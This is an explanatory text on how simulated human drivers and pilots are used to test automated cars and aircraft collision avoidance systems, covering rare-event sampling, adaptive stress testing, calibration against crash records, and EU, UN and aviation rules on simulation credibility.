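Waymo's challenge uses eight-second runs, which are too short to show whether traffic stays realistic for long. It also leaves out vehicles that arrive after the simulation starts, such as a car emerging from behind a truck. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) therefore compares how many vehicles enter and leave during longer runs, which can show whether the simulated road gradually empties or fills up.

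Another useful test is whether the traffic forms stop-and-go waves, in which drivers brake and speed up again with no obstacle ahead. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested for tuning a traffic simulator reproduced these waves adequately. A method that improved the measure it was tuned for did not necessarily improve the others. A 10% change in settings that researchers don't usually tune could more than double the error in simulated speeds. A tester who needs realistic congestion, and the rear-end conflicts that come with it, has to check for it separately.

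### Asking people whether a driver is real

People can notice odd behaviour that no one has thought to measure. In the simplest test, they watch pairs of clips, one recorded and one simulated, and say which is real. If they can't tell the difference, they will be right about half the time. With 100 independent answers, guessing gives between 40% and 60% correct in about 95% of tests, so a result of 55% is weak evidence that people can tell the clips apart. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, which increases the uncertainty.

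Viewers may spot a car that trembles while stationary, turns too smoothly or stops for no reason. The tester should display and smooth the real and simulated clips in the same way, because otherwise viewers could identify the real one from its tracking errors. Asking viewers to explain their choices helps the tester separate faults in the driving from faults in the animation.

Asking viewers to tell real traffic from simulated traffic is a poor way to detect missing human errors. Suppose real drivers overlook a hazard once in 1,000 encounters and simulated drivers never do. A person who watches recordings of 50 real encounters has only about a 5% chance of seeing such a mistake, and may then take the real driver for a simulated one because the mistake looks so strange. A simulation could therefore convince every viewer even though its drivers are much safer than real ones.

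Interacting with a simulated driver tests its realism more strictly than watching it does. A participant in a driving simulator could approach a junction where either a model or another person controls the oncoming car, and then judge which it was. Participants can edge forward or slow down to see how the other driver responds, which would expose a model that follows a convincing path but ignores them. The tester can also compare how participants drive when they meet the model and when they meet a person. If they wait longer or brake harder for the model, its behaviour differs from a person's in a way that affects other drivers, even if no participant can say what the difference is.

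## Estimating rare accidents from simulated human behaviour

If simulated drivers and pilots have accidents as rarely as real ones do, testers use nearly all their computing time on uneventful runs. Test flights can't supply the missing accident data because, according to Katz and colleagues, developers of collision avoidance systems can fly only a few scripted encounters and must keep the aircraft safely apart. To see enough accidents, testers have to make simulated people behave dangerously more often than real people do, while keeping track of the real frequency.

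### Why plain simulation is slow

In plain simulation, the tester runs the human model as it is and divides the number of crashes by the number of runs. If a crash has probability p, the standard error after n runs, as a fraction of p, is about

1/√(np).

Here np is the expected number of crashes, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If the probability of a crash is one in a million per run, that means about 100 million runs. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

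Complete driving software runs slowly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a simulated urban course. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces crashes sooner by drawing each run x from an altered distribution q, in which dangerous behaviour is common, instead of the human model's distribution p. The estimate is

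P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the run's weight. The estimate is right on average, provided that q gives some chance to every crash that is possible under p.

Suppose the human model makes a dangerous cut-in with probability 0.0001 per run, and the tester raises that probability to 10%. Each cut-in is then given a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the system under test crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, 100,000 runs contain about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The weighted total is 0.1 crashes in 100,000 runs, or one crash per million runs. The standard error is 10% of this estimate, the same as after 100 million runs at the original cut-in probability.

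Now suppose real drivers make such cut-ins ten times as often as the tester assumed, with probability 0.001. Each simulated cut-in should have counted as 0.01, and the true risk is ten in a million. The test would still give an estimate of one in a million, however many runs the tester makes. Ten million runs would reduce the standard error to 1%, making the wrong answer look more certain. If engineers later find the right probability, they can correct the weights without repeating the runs.

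In a run with many choices, the weight is the product of the ratios at every choice the program altered. If each ratio averages 1 with a variance of 0.1, independently of the others, the weight has a variance of 0.6 when five choices are altered and almost 14,000 when 100 are. In the second case, a few runs with huge weights dominate the estimate. Efficient methods therefore alter as few choices as possible.

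The ideal q would contain only crashes, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the crash probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this q requires knowing that probability in advance, so practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method starts with a simple family of distributions, keeps the runs that came closest to a crash, fits the distribution to them and repeats.

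Subset simulation, which *From Research to Practice* (2026) recommends for rare but realistic traffic situations, instead divides a failure into stages. A one-in-a-million crash might become six stages with a one-in-ten chance each, and each later stage starts from the most dangerous runs of the one before. If the runs were independent, about 32,000 in total would give a 10% standard error. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already used similar methods, but that scenarios with many variables were still a problem.

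### Choosing samples with a bounded-rationality driver

A model of human behaviour can also guide the choice of q. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, simulated a driver who cuts in front of an automated car and chooses a speed and a gap. The driver has three utilities, for the gap, the time to collision and progress, and a separate rationality parameter λ for each. A positive λ favours actions with high utility, and a negative λ favours actions with low utility. For a utility u between −1 and 1, the probability density is

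λ exp(λ(1 + u)) / (exp(2λ) − 1),

and the driver's policy is the average of the three densities.

The signs of the three parameters define eight styles of driving. For example, a driver with negative values for gap and time to collision but a positive value for progress cuts in fast and close. The program first picks a style, favouring those that have caused the most near-crashes, and then tries different values of λ within that style. It sometimes accepts a worse option to avoid getting stuck early. The policy that causes near-crashes most often becomes q, so the engineer also learns which kind of driver tends to cause them.

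Sarkar and Czarnecki took the automated car's starting speeds from a Michigan dataset with 74,449 recorded cut-ins. They counted a near-crash when the gap shrank to a centimetre or less while the automated car was moving. They report that their sampler was about 10,000 times better than plain sampling, and that it was 33% faster than cross-entropy sampling and had 99% less variance.

The first of these claims conflicts with the paper's own figures. Near-crashes occurred in 0.056% of plain runs, 3.36% of runs with the new sampler and 4.07% with cross-entropy. Importance sampling can't reduce the number of runs needed by much more than it raises the frequency of the event, because an estimate based on N crashes has a relative standard error of about 1/√N even if all the weights are equal. The new sampler's gain over plain sampling is therefore at most about 60-fold. Cross-entropy also has the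 higher near-crash rate in these figures, which contradicts the paper's text, so the two rates may be swapped. Even if they are, the new sampler's gain would be less than 100-fold.

The 99% reduction in the variance of the weights may be real, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. A sampler that keeps finding one type of near-crash can have steady weights while missing the others.

### Adaptive stress testing

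Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure instead of estimating a rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. A reinforcement learning program acts as the opponent and chooses the random events in the simulation, such as a pilot's decision to turn. Its reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision
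- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability density of the chosen event.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program ranks the most likely path to a near mid-air collision highest among all such paths.

The researchers could run ACAS X but could not see its internal state, so the program controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the program could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which divides the search between the best sequences found so far and new ones.

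The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while plain sampling with the same computing time found none. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. Several failures depended on this delay. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot responded. The pilot then began the climb from below the other aircraft.

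With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they stayed at similar altitudes. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the 28 showed that ACAS X's later alerts can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

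### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to estimate an accident rate. Its simulated drivers normally follow a model built from recorded traffic, which gives the probability of each of 33 possible actions every tenth of a second. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The other vehicles keep following the traffic model, which limits how much the importance weights vary.

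Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because very few moments in traffic affect whether a crash follows. The dense version discards all other moments and links the critical ones, so that the reward from a crash reaches the decisions that led to it. In one comparison, the dense version discarded 99.3% of time steps and learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version, trained on every step, failed to learn.

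When the goal is to estimate a crash rate, the reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because these weights make the estimate noisy. A network trained only on runs from its own policy can then improve its reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate, which makes the reported crash rate too low. Feng and colleagues observed such an underestimate, so they gathered the training runs with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

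The table gives the number of tests needed for a margin of error of 30% at 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
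| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent as in plain simulation, but the unequal weights reduced the speed-up to 2,100 times. The much larger speed-ups come from track tests in which a real car drove among virtual ones, and these tests used simpler driver models. None of the figures include the computing time for training, which ran on 500 processor cores, although the same trained traffic also worked for a second automated driving model.

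Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with plain simulation of the same driver models. If the simulated drivers cut in less often than real drivers do, both methods will give the same wrong estimate on average.

### Calibrating the errors before speeding up the test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same research group, addresses this weakness by first adjusting the simulated human errors to match crash records. Every simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. The program compares the resulting mix of crash types with real records, multiplies each error's probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and repeats the process. NeuralNDE also matched crash records, but by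 adjusting how many predicted conflicts it let through.

The finished simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. As with NeuralNDE, the match is partly a result of the calibration. The simulated drivers also make only one kind of error. The simulation has no direct counterpart to a driver who sees the other car but misjudges the gap, although in the crash study that Liu and colleagues cite, bad decisions account for 33% of errors and failures to recognise a hazard for 41%.

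The program then uses importance sampling to make one vehicle at a time behave dangerously. It estimates danger from how a human driver would cope in the automated car's place, so it could miss situations that only the automated car handles badly. Mixing in some natural driving guards against this, and Liu and colleagues say their method does so. But their printed formula leaves out the natural driving and multiplies the rest by 3,000, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. Anyone repeating the test would need the program's actual settings.

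Autoware crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers had bypassed its perception software and given it the exact positions of other vehicles. At that rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so this test doesn't show how well the method works for a car as safe as a human driver. The test did reveal useful faults, including one where Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout after a car edged into its path, which the developers fixed.

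### A list of failures or an accident rate

The roundabout fault was worth fixing even if nobody knew how often it would occur. Estimating an accident rate places different demands on the human model than listing plausible failures does.

| | List of plausible failures | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the human model must get right | Which dangerous actions people could take | How often people take each action, in each situation |
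| If a probability is ten times too low | The failure may drop down the list | The risk from that action is ten times too low |
| Crashes that no driver could avoid | The tester can leave them out | The tester must count them |

The overall frequency of an error isn't enough to estimate an accident rate, because people may err more often in the most dangerous situations, as pilots did when they ignored advisories.

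The share of searches that find a failure also doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary encounters. Lee and colleagues' search found failures in 18% of encounters, but a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in only about one in 5,700 of almost six million ordinary simulated encounters. The most likely failure may also account for little of the total risk. If its probability is one in a billion and 1,000 other failures are each half as likely, the total probability of failure is about 500 times higher.

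A list of failures should cover many kinds. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a generative neural network to produce sensor errors that lead to collisions. It measures the share of runs that end in a collision, how well the runs match the common types of failure, and how much of the full variety of failures they cover. Without the last two measures, a network that repeated a single crash would get a perfect score. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) explains that the choice of starting situation also matters. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous and one response in 1,000 to it leads to failure, finding one failure takes about a million samples even with a perfect model of the responses, unless the program also seeks out dangerous situations.

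Liu and colleagues' second test, modelled on a driving licence exam, ranked cut-ins by how hard the automated car would have to brake, compared with human drivers in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. High-risk cases require harder braking than 99% of those drivers used, and the researchers excluded cases that would require harder braking than any of them managed. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, but it failed eight of the 14 skills in the exam and hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs. The cases were deliberately difficult, so that percentage can't be used as an accident rate.

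### Keeping adversarial drivers plausible

A program rewarded only for crashes will find crashes that no human driver would cause. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a network controlled the eight nearest cars and received 20 points whenever the automated car crashed, and in one result three cars worked together to box it in. Real drivers make mistakes separately and don't know what the automated car will do next. Lu and colleagues write that many adversarial methods change the starting conditions or rely on hand-written goals, which can also make the behaviour less natural.

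Adaptive stress testing rewards likely events, but its penalty for finding no failure is far larger than its penalty for choosing an unlikely one. One path that Lee and colleagues found had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which adds a penalty of only about 40 because the program uses the natural logarithm of the density. If distance is measured in feet, missing the other aircraft by 600 feet adds a penalty of 600. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) makes the penalty for finding no failure infinite. The program will therefore choose a very unlikely failure over none, so an expert has to review the results.

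Lee and colleagues dismissed some failures as extremely rare, including sudden climbs or dives just before two aircraft passed each other. Real pilots would have received an earlier traffic warning, which the simulator left out. In other failures, simulated pilots flew against an advisory for five seconds before obeying it, which the researchers also considered very rare. But in the Boston radar recordings, 24% of pilots moved in the opposite direction after a climb advisory. Most of the simulated failures needed very aggressive manoeuvres, so they may still be rare, but recorded behaviour is a better guide to their frequency than the researchers' expectations.

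A stricter limit is to choose dangerous actions in proportion to the probability that a human would take them multiplied by the probability that they would cause a crash. Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use this product to identify dangerous manoeuvres. Suppose a driver has a one in a thousand chance of cutting in, which causes a crash 20% of the time, and a one in a billion chance of swerving head-on, which causes a crash 90% of the time. The program then chooses the cut-in more than 200,000 times as often as the swerve, and it never chooses an action that has zero probability in the human model.

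Altering only one vehicle at a time also prevents the simulation from coordinating several vehicles to cause a crash. However, it makes crashes caused by two drivers' simultaneous mistakes only somewhat more frequent, so the estimate of their contribution to the overall crash rate remains noisy.

Likelihood limits can also remove real human errors. A driver model without memory gives a long lapse of attention a probability near zero, so any sensible limit would exclude it. The model should instead represent the lapse as a single event with a duration, as Liu and colleagues do with overlooked vehicles. The limit then allows the error if real drivers make it often enough.

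An adversarial driver can also be implausible in the last second before impact, when real people usually try to avoid the crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses this by retrieving records of real crashes and using the drivers' behaviour as a guide. With these records, the simulated response to danger began earlier and grew stronger as the collision approached. When a simulated driver notices too late and brakes, the gap and closing speed change, and the automated car may have a way to avoid the collision. This is a different test from whether the car can escape an attack by a program that steers steadily into it.

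## Deciding whether a simulated safety result can be relied on

An assessor, who may work for a regulator, an airline or the manufacturer, eventually has to accept or reject the evidence from a simulation. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, say that how accurate a human model needs to be depends on its use. The more an aspect of human behaviour affects the outcome of an encounter, the more accurately the model has to represent it.

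Markkula and Dogar suggest that a simple model may be enough for plain car-following if the simulated drivers keep their speeds and decelerations within the usual human range. When cars merge and change lanes, the drivers also need consistent goals, and they have to show what they intend and respond when others do the same. Markkula and Dogar present these requirements as a hypothesis. One way to test it is to remove one ability at a time and see whether the outcomes change, as Schumann and colleagues later did with their model of emergency reactions.

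Even for car-following, a safety test needs to simulate more than typical behaviour. A simulated lead driver who never reacts late or brakes too hard is safer to follow than a real one, so a car developed with that model may not be defensive enough. Markkula and Dogar suggest that it could be sufficient for the model to produce these extremes without representing their causes. That is reasonable if the test only needs late braking to happen as often as it does now, but it won't work if the new car changes where people look, because that would also change how often they brake late.

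How accurate a human model needs to be also depends on how close the simulated result is to the limit, so the same model can be accurate enough to approve one car but not another. Suppose a car is allowed at most 2 crashes per million miles, and its crash rate is proportional to how often other drivers cut in dangerously. If the simulation gives 0.5 crashes per million miles, real drivers could cut in up to four times as often as the model predicts and the car would still pass. If it gives 1.8, the car would fail if real drivers cut in just over 11% more often than predicted.

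### Rerunning the test with other human models

Some conclusions hardly depend on simulated people. Whether a car stops for a parked lorry on an empty road is a matter of sensors, software and brakes. Whether it can merge into dense traffic depends heavily on the other drivers. For each conclusion of this second kind, the assessor can ask the tester to:

1. Name the human behaviour on which the conclusion depends, such as how quickly the following driver reacts.
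2. Choose several models that differ in this behaviour and have all passed a check against recorded behaviour.
3. Run the same scenarios with each model.
4. See whether the pass or the ranking of systems changes.
5. Report the result for every model, including the highest and lowest.

The tester should choose the models before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to find a reason to drop the one that makes the system fail.

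In this invented example, two automated driving systems have to stay below 2 crashes per million miles. System A brakes sharply whenever its confidence is low, and system B brakes later and more smoothly.

| Human model | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive drivers with noisy choices | 0.8 | 1.2 | A |
| Level-k drivers who misjudge others | 1.1 | 1.6 | A |
| Drivers who sometimes look away | 2.6 | 1.7 | B |

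A tester who used only the first model would recommend A. Under the third model, A fails and ranks below B, because distracted drivers run into the back of it when it brakes sharply. Both systems average 1.5 across the models, so the tester should report the ranges, which are 0.8 to 2.6 for A and 1.2 to 1.7 for B. B passes with every model, but the evidence doesn't show which system is safer.

The next step is to find out how many distracted drivers it would take to change the decision. Suppose each crash involves one other driver, and a share w of drivers behave as in the third model and the rest as in the first. The crash rates are then

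A: 0.8 + 1.8w and B: 1.2 + 0.5w.

They are equal when w is about 31%, and A reaches the limit when w is 67%. The assessor could use recordings of drivers' eye movements to estimate w. If the recordings put w well below 31%, A is the better choice after all, at least between these two models.

B's pass also depends on having enough simulated crashes. If the rate of 1.7 comes from 100 independent crashes, its 95% margin of error is about 20%, and the upper end is 2.03. About 125 crashes would bring the upper end just below 2. More runs don't reduce the differences between the human models, so the tester should report the uncertainty from those differences separately from the margin of error.

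Published tests show that such reversals are a practical concern. Li and colleagues' highway controllers looked safe until the surrounding cars began to change lanes, and the estimated risk with TCAS rose with each of Londner and Moss's four pilot models. Even a range of estimates from several models can be too narrow, because the estimates may be close together but all wrong if every model leaves out drunk drivers.

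### What physical tests can confirm

Manufacturers often support a simulation by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track. This is a good check on the simulated car, because the real one may brake less sharply or detect a pedestrian later. It is a poor check on the simulated people, because the "pedestrian" on a track is usually a dummy on a moving platform and the other drivers follow instructions. In Feng and colleagues' track tests, the car was real but the traffic around it was virtual. Simulation and track results can therefore agree closely even when the human model is badly wrong.

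Flight recordings have provided a clearer test of a human model, because they showed that pilots rarely respond as the designers of TCAS had assumed. Guendel and colleagues' model closely matched their remote pilots, but this is weaker evidence because those pilots were flying a simulator.

For cars, it is easy to find agreement between simulated and real-world results that means little. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Waymo's software avoided 32 (82%) of the 39 crashes in which it had to respond to someone else's mistake. On real roads, Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The match is a coincidence. The first figure is for an early version of the software in reconstructed fatal crashes, while the second covers several later versions and all injury crashes, including those that a human driver in the car's place would have started.

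A fair comparison between simulation and real driving uses the same software, the same kind of road and the same definition of an event, and the tester writes down the prediction first. Suppose the simulation predicts that other drivers will cut in less than a second ahead of the car 40 times in 10,000 miles. If they do so 60 times in real driving, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it usually produces a difference of no more than about 12. The tester can then conclude, without waiting for a crash, that the human model is wrong about cut-ins.

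### Putting real people in the simulator

In a human-in-the-loop simulator, a person drives or flies through a virtual scene that responds to the controls. Researchers can put the person in an emergency that would be too dangerous to stage on a road, and repeat it exactly for the next participant. They can also let people interact with an automated car's software before it is released.

Participants in simulator studies know that nothing can hurt them. They may accept a gap they would refuse in real traffic, or pay more attention than usual because someone is watching. Many simulators also can't reproduce the feeling of hard braking. After the first emergency, participants expect another, so only the first one shows how they react to a surprise.

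These weaknesses affect comparisons less than absolute numbers. If drivers in a simulation react half a second sooner with one warning display than with another, they may well react sooner with it on the road too, even if both simulated reaction times are too short. An assessor should be more doubtful of a crash rate based on those reaction times.

Simulator studies are also too small to show how often people make rare mistakes. If 5% of drivers would fail to react at all, a study with 22 participants has a 32% chance of including none of them. For a mistake that one driver in a thousand makes, the chance is 98%. Such studies can help show how a mistake happens, but estimating how often it happens requires road or flight data.

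### What the EU and UN rules require

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have a separate part on the credibility of simulation. According to the text on EUR-Lex, assessors must consider five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how well it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules to add requirements for automated valet parking but left this part unchanged.

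Several of the requirements apply to human models. Manufacturers have to justify their assumptions, identify the parameters that affect the results most, and estimate how uncertain those parameters are. They also have to distinguish between variation that will always exist, such as differences between drivers' reactions, and uncertainty that more data could reduce, such as uncertainty about the average reaction time. If the results are uncertain, they have to add a safety margin. Random models must be repeatable, so that an assessor can rerun a particular simulated crash.

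The rules suggest rerunning a test with other models. Manufacturers must give quantitative evidence of how much a simulation's structure affects its results, for example by "comparing the output of different modelling approaches whenever possible". An assessor can cite this wording when asking for a second human model.

Yet the part on credibility contains no specific requirement for models of human behaviour. The closest it comes is "road user interaction", which appears in brackets as one example of what a manufacturer may validate. A manufacturer could therefore document its radar and brake models thoroughly and say little about its simulated drivers. The main safeguard is that approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must also carry out or witness physical tests, but those on a track are limited because they use dummies or drivers following instructions.

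The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Because countries belong to different vehicle agreements, the framework consists of two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

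Both instruments depend less on fixed tests than on a safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the drafts rely more on this argument, safety management and monitoring after release than on pass/fail criteria. Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Relying on a safety case allows flexibility, which is useful because no fixed list of tests suits every vehicle, but much then depends on whether the assessor asks the right questions about the simulated people.

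Guidance on the UN rules may help with this. Under a European Commission proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the guidance would explain that other road users in tests should cover a broad enough range of real behaviour. The proposal also discusses how many participants a test needs, so it may be more about real people than simulated ones. Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors request evidence on situations the manufacturer left out and ask for variations on those it tested. An assessor could then ask for the distracted drivers who made system A fail. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs expects the vote in March.

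The older Regulation 157 does describe human models, but it uses its two reference drivers as benchmarks for the automated car, not to simulate the traffic around it. Olleja and colleagues tested both on real near-crashes and argue that such models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them, which suggests that a model can be written into law too early.

### The pilot in aviation standards

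Aviation standards are more specific about the human behaviour they assume. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for TCAS, in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, uses the standard pilot that the system's designers assumed. With that pilot, TCAS must reduce expected collisions to at most 18% of the number without it when the other aircraft has no such system. When both aircraft have TCAS, the limit is 4% if both pilots respond and 32% if the other pilot doesn't.

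A fixed pilot model makes it easy to compare systems, because a manufacturer can't improve its result by assuming quicker reactions. The 32% limit also partly accounts for disobedience. But in all three cases the pilot of the aircraft being assessed gives the standard response, which is uncommon in the radar recordings. Meeting the limits is therefore good evidence about the alerting logic but weaker evidence about the risk in service. To judge that risk, an assessor should also see results with response rates that vary by encounter.

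The American standards body RTCA publishes standards for ACAS X and, in its document DO-365, for detect-and-avoid systems on unmanned aircraft. A detect-and-avoid system usually leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the remote pilot, so a model of that pilot needs more than a fixed delay and acceleration. The assessor needs to know how the simulated pilot chooses a direction, how much time the model includes for a call to air traffic control, and whether the pilot ever ignores an alert. Guendel and colleagues' model covers the first two but doesn't include pilots who deliberately ignore a persistent alert.

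### Which behaviours the test has covered

An assessor also needs to know what the simulated people did during the test. Behaviour coverage measures how much of the relevant range of behaviour a test included. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes several provisions on it from the new UN regulation in its article *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. These require assessors to check that simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case, and manufacturers to explain their coverage measures and targets. None of the quoted provisions sets a standard for a model of human drivers.

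A high coverage percentage can be misleading. Suppose a tester divides encounters into three gap lengths, three closing speeds and four reactions by the other driver, which makes 36 combinations. A test that includes 34 of them has 94% coverage, but it may leave out most of the serious crashes if the missing two are late braking and no braking at a short gap and high closing speed. The tester also has to draw the list of combinations from recordings and crash reports, because if the list includes only what the human model can do, a model without distracted drivers can reach 100% coverage.

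*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured coverage with simulated pedestrians beside a 99-metre stretch of road. Some stepped out at random, some when the car came near, and others planned ahead or learned by trial and error. A test stopped and counted as interesting when a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With few pedestrians, the more capable ones covered fewer situations because they produced interesting tests sooner, which ended those tests earlier. Since coverage fell as individual tests became more useful, an assessor shouldn't rank two test programmes by coverage alone.

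The pedestrians that planned ahead tried to get close to the car, spend little time on the road and seldom change direction. The last two goals make their paths look more natural, but people crossing a road don't usually try to get close to a car. Testing with such a pedestrian can fill a gap in coverage, but it doesn't show that a real person would behave that way.

### One human model in several simulators

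Rerunning a test with three human models takes a lot of work if engineers have to rewrite each model for every simulator. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (Geller, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by combining two existing standards. The Open Simulation Interface fixes the format of the messages between the simulator and the driver model. The simulator sends the lanes and the positions of other road users, and the model sends back its own car's new position. The Functional Mock-up Interface packages the model as a unit that different programs can load.

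The researchers ran one driver model in three widely used simulators, OpenPASS, CARLA and CarMaker, and report that it behaved consistently in all of them. An independent laboratory assessing a safety result can therefore run the manufacturer's driver model in its own simulator, and if the crash rate changes, something other than the driver model is responsible. The laboratory can also keep the simulator and replace the driver model, as the comparison of systems A and B requires.

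Consistent results across simulators are evidence about the software, but they don't show that the driver model is realistic, because a simulated driver who reacts too quickly will do so in every simulator. Laboratories that share a driver model also need to share its settings, including how often the driver makes a new decision. Otherwise, they may get different crash rates from what appears to be the same driver model.

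### When people change how they drive

A model of human drivers can be accurate when an automated car is approved but wrong a year later, because people may change how they drive around such cars. Once they know that the cars always give way, some may pull out in front of them more often, while others may keep further back because they expect sudden braking. Even recordings from the cars' first few weeks on the road can be misleading, because they may mostly show curiosity or caution that wears off.

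Suppose 5% of drivers turn across the automated car's path when it leaves them a three-second gap, and the simulation gives 1.2 crashes per million miles, all from such turns. If the share rises to 15% as drivers learn that the car will brake, and each turn is as dangerous as before, the rate rises to 3.6. A safety limit of 2 crashes per million miles would be reached at a share of only 8.3%. The rate rises even though the car's software hasn't changed, and the original result may have been correct for drivers at the time.

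Simulator studies can give some warning that people will learn to exploit an autonomous car, provided the same participants meet it many times over several days. They may take more chances than they would on the road, but a steady daily increase in risk-taking would suggest that they are learning to do this. The tester could then add models of these bolder drivers to the simulation before the car is released.

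After release, the best source of evidence is the fleet. The EU rules on EUR-Lex require manufacturers to report every year and show that safety in service is consistent with the assessment made before sale. Most of the events they must list are crashes, faults and problems with the automated vehicle or its users. A change in other drivers' habits would have to be reported as a newly identified safety-relevant scenario, which a manufacturer might not recognise until after a crash.

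It would be better to monitor the behaviour the approval depends on. In the example, the manufacturer would count how many drivers take three-second gaps and repeat the simulation if the share passed, say, 7%. If the true share were 5%, about 50 drivers would turn in 1,000 such gaps, and a count of 80 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. An assessor could make this count a condition of approval and set a date by which the manufacturer must show that the simulated drivers still resemble the real drivers around its cars.
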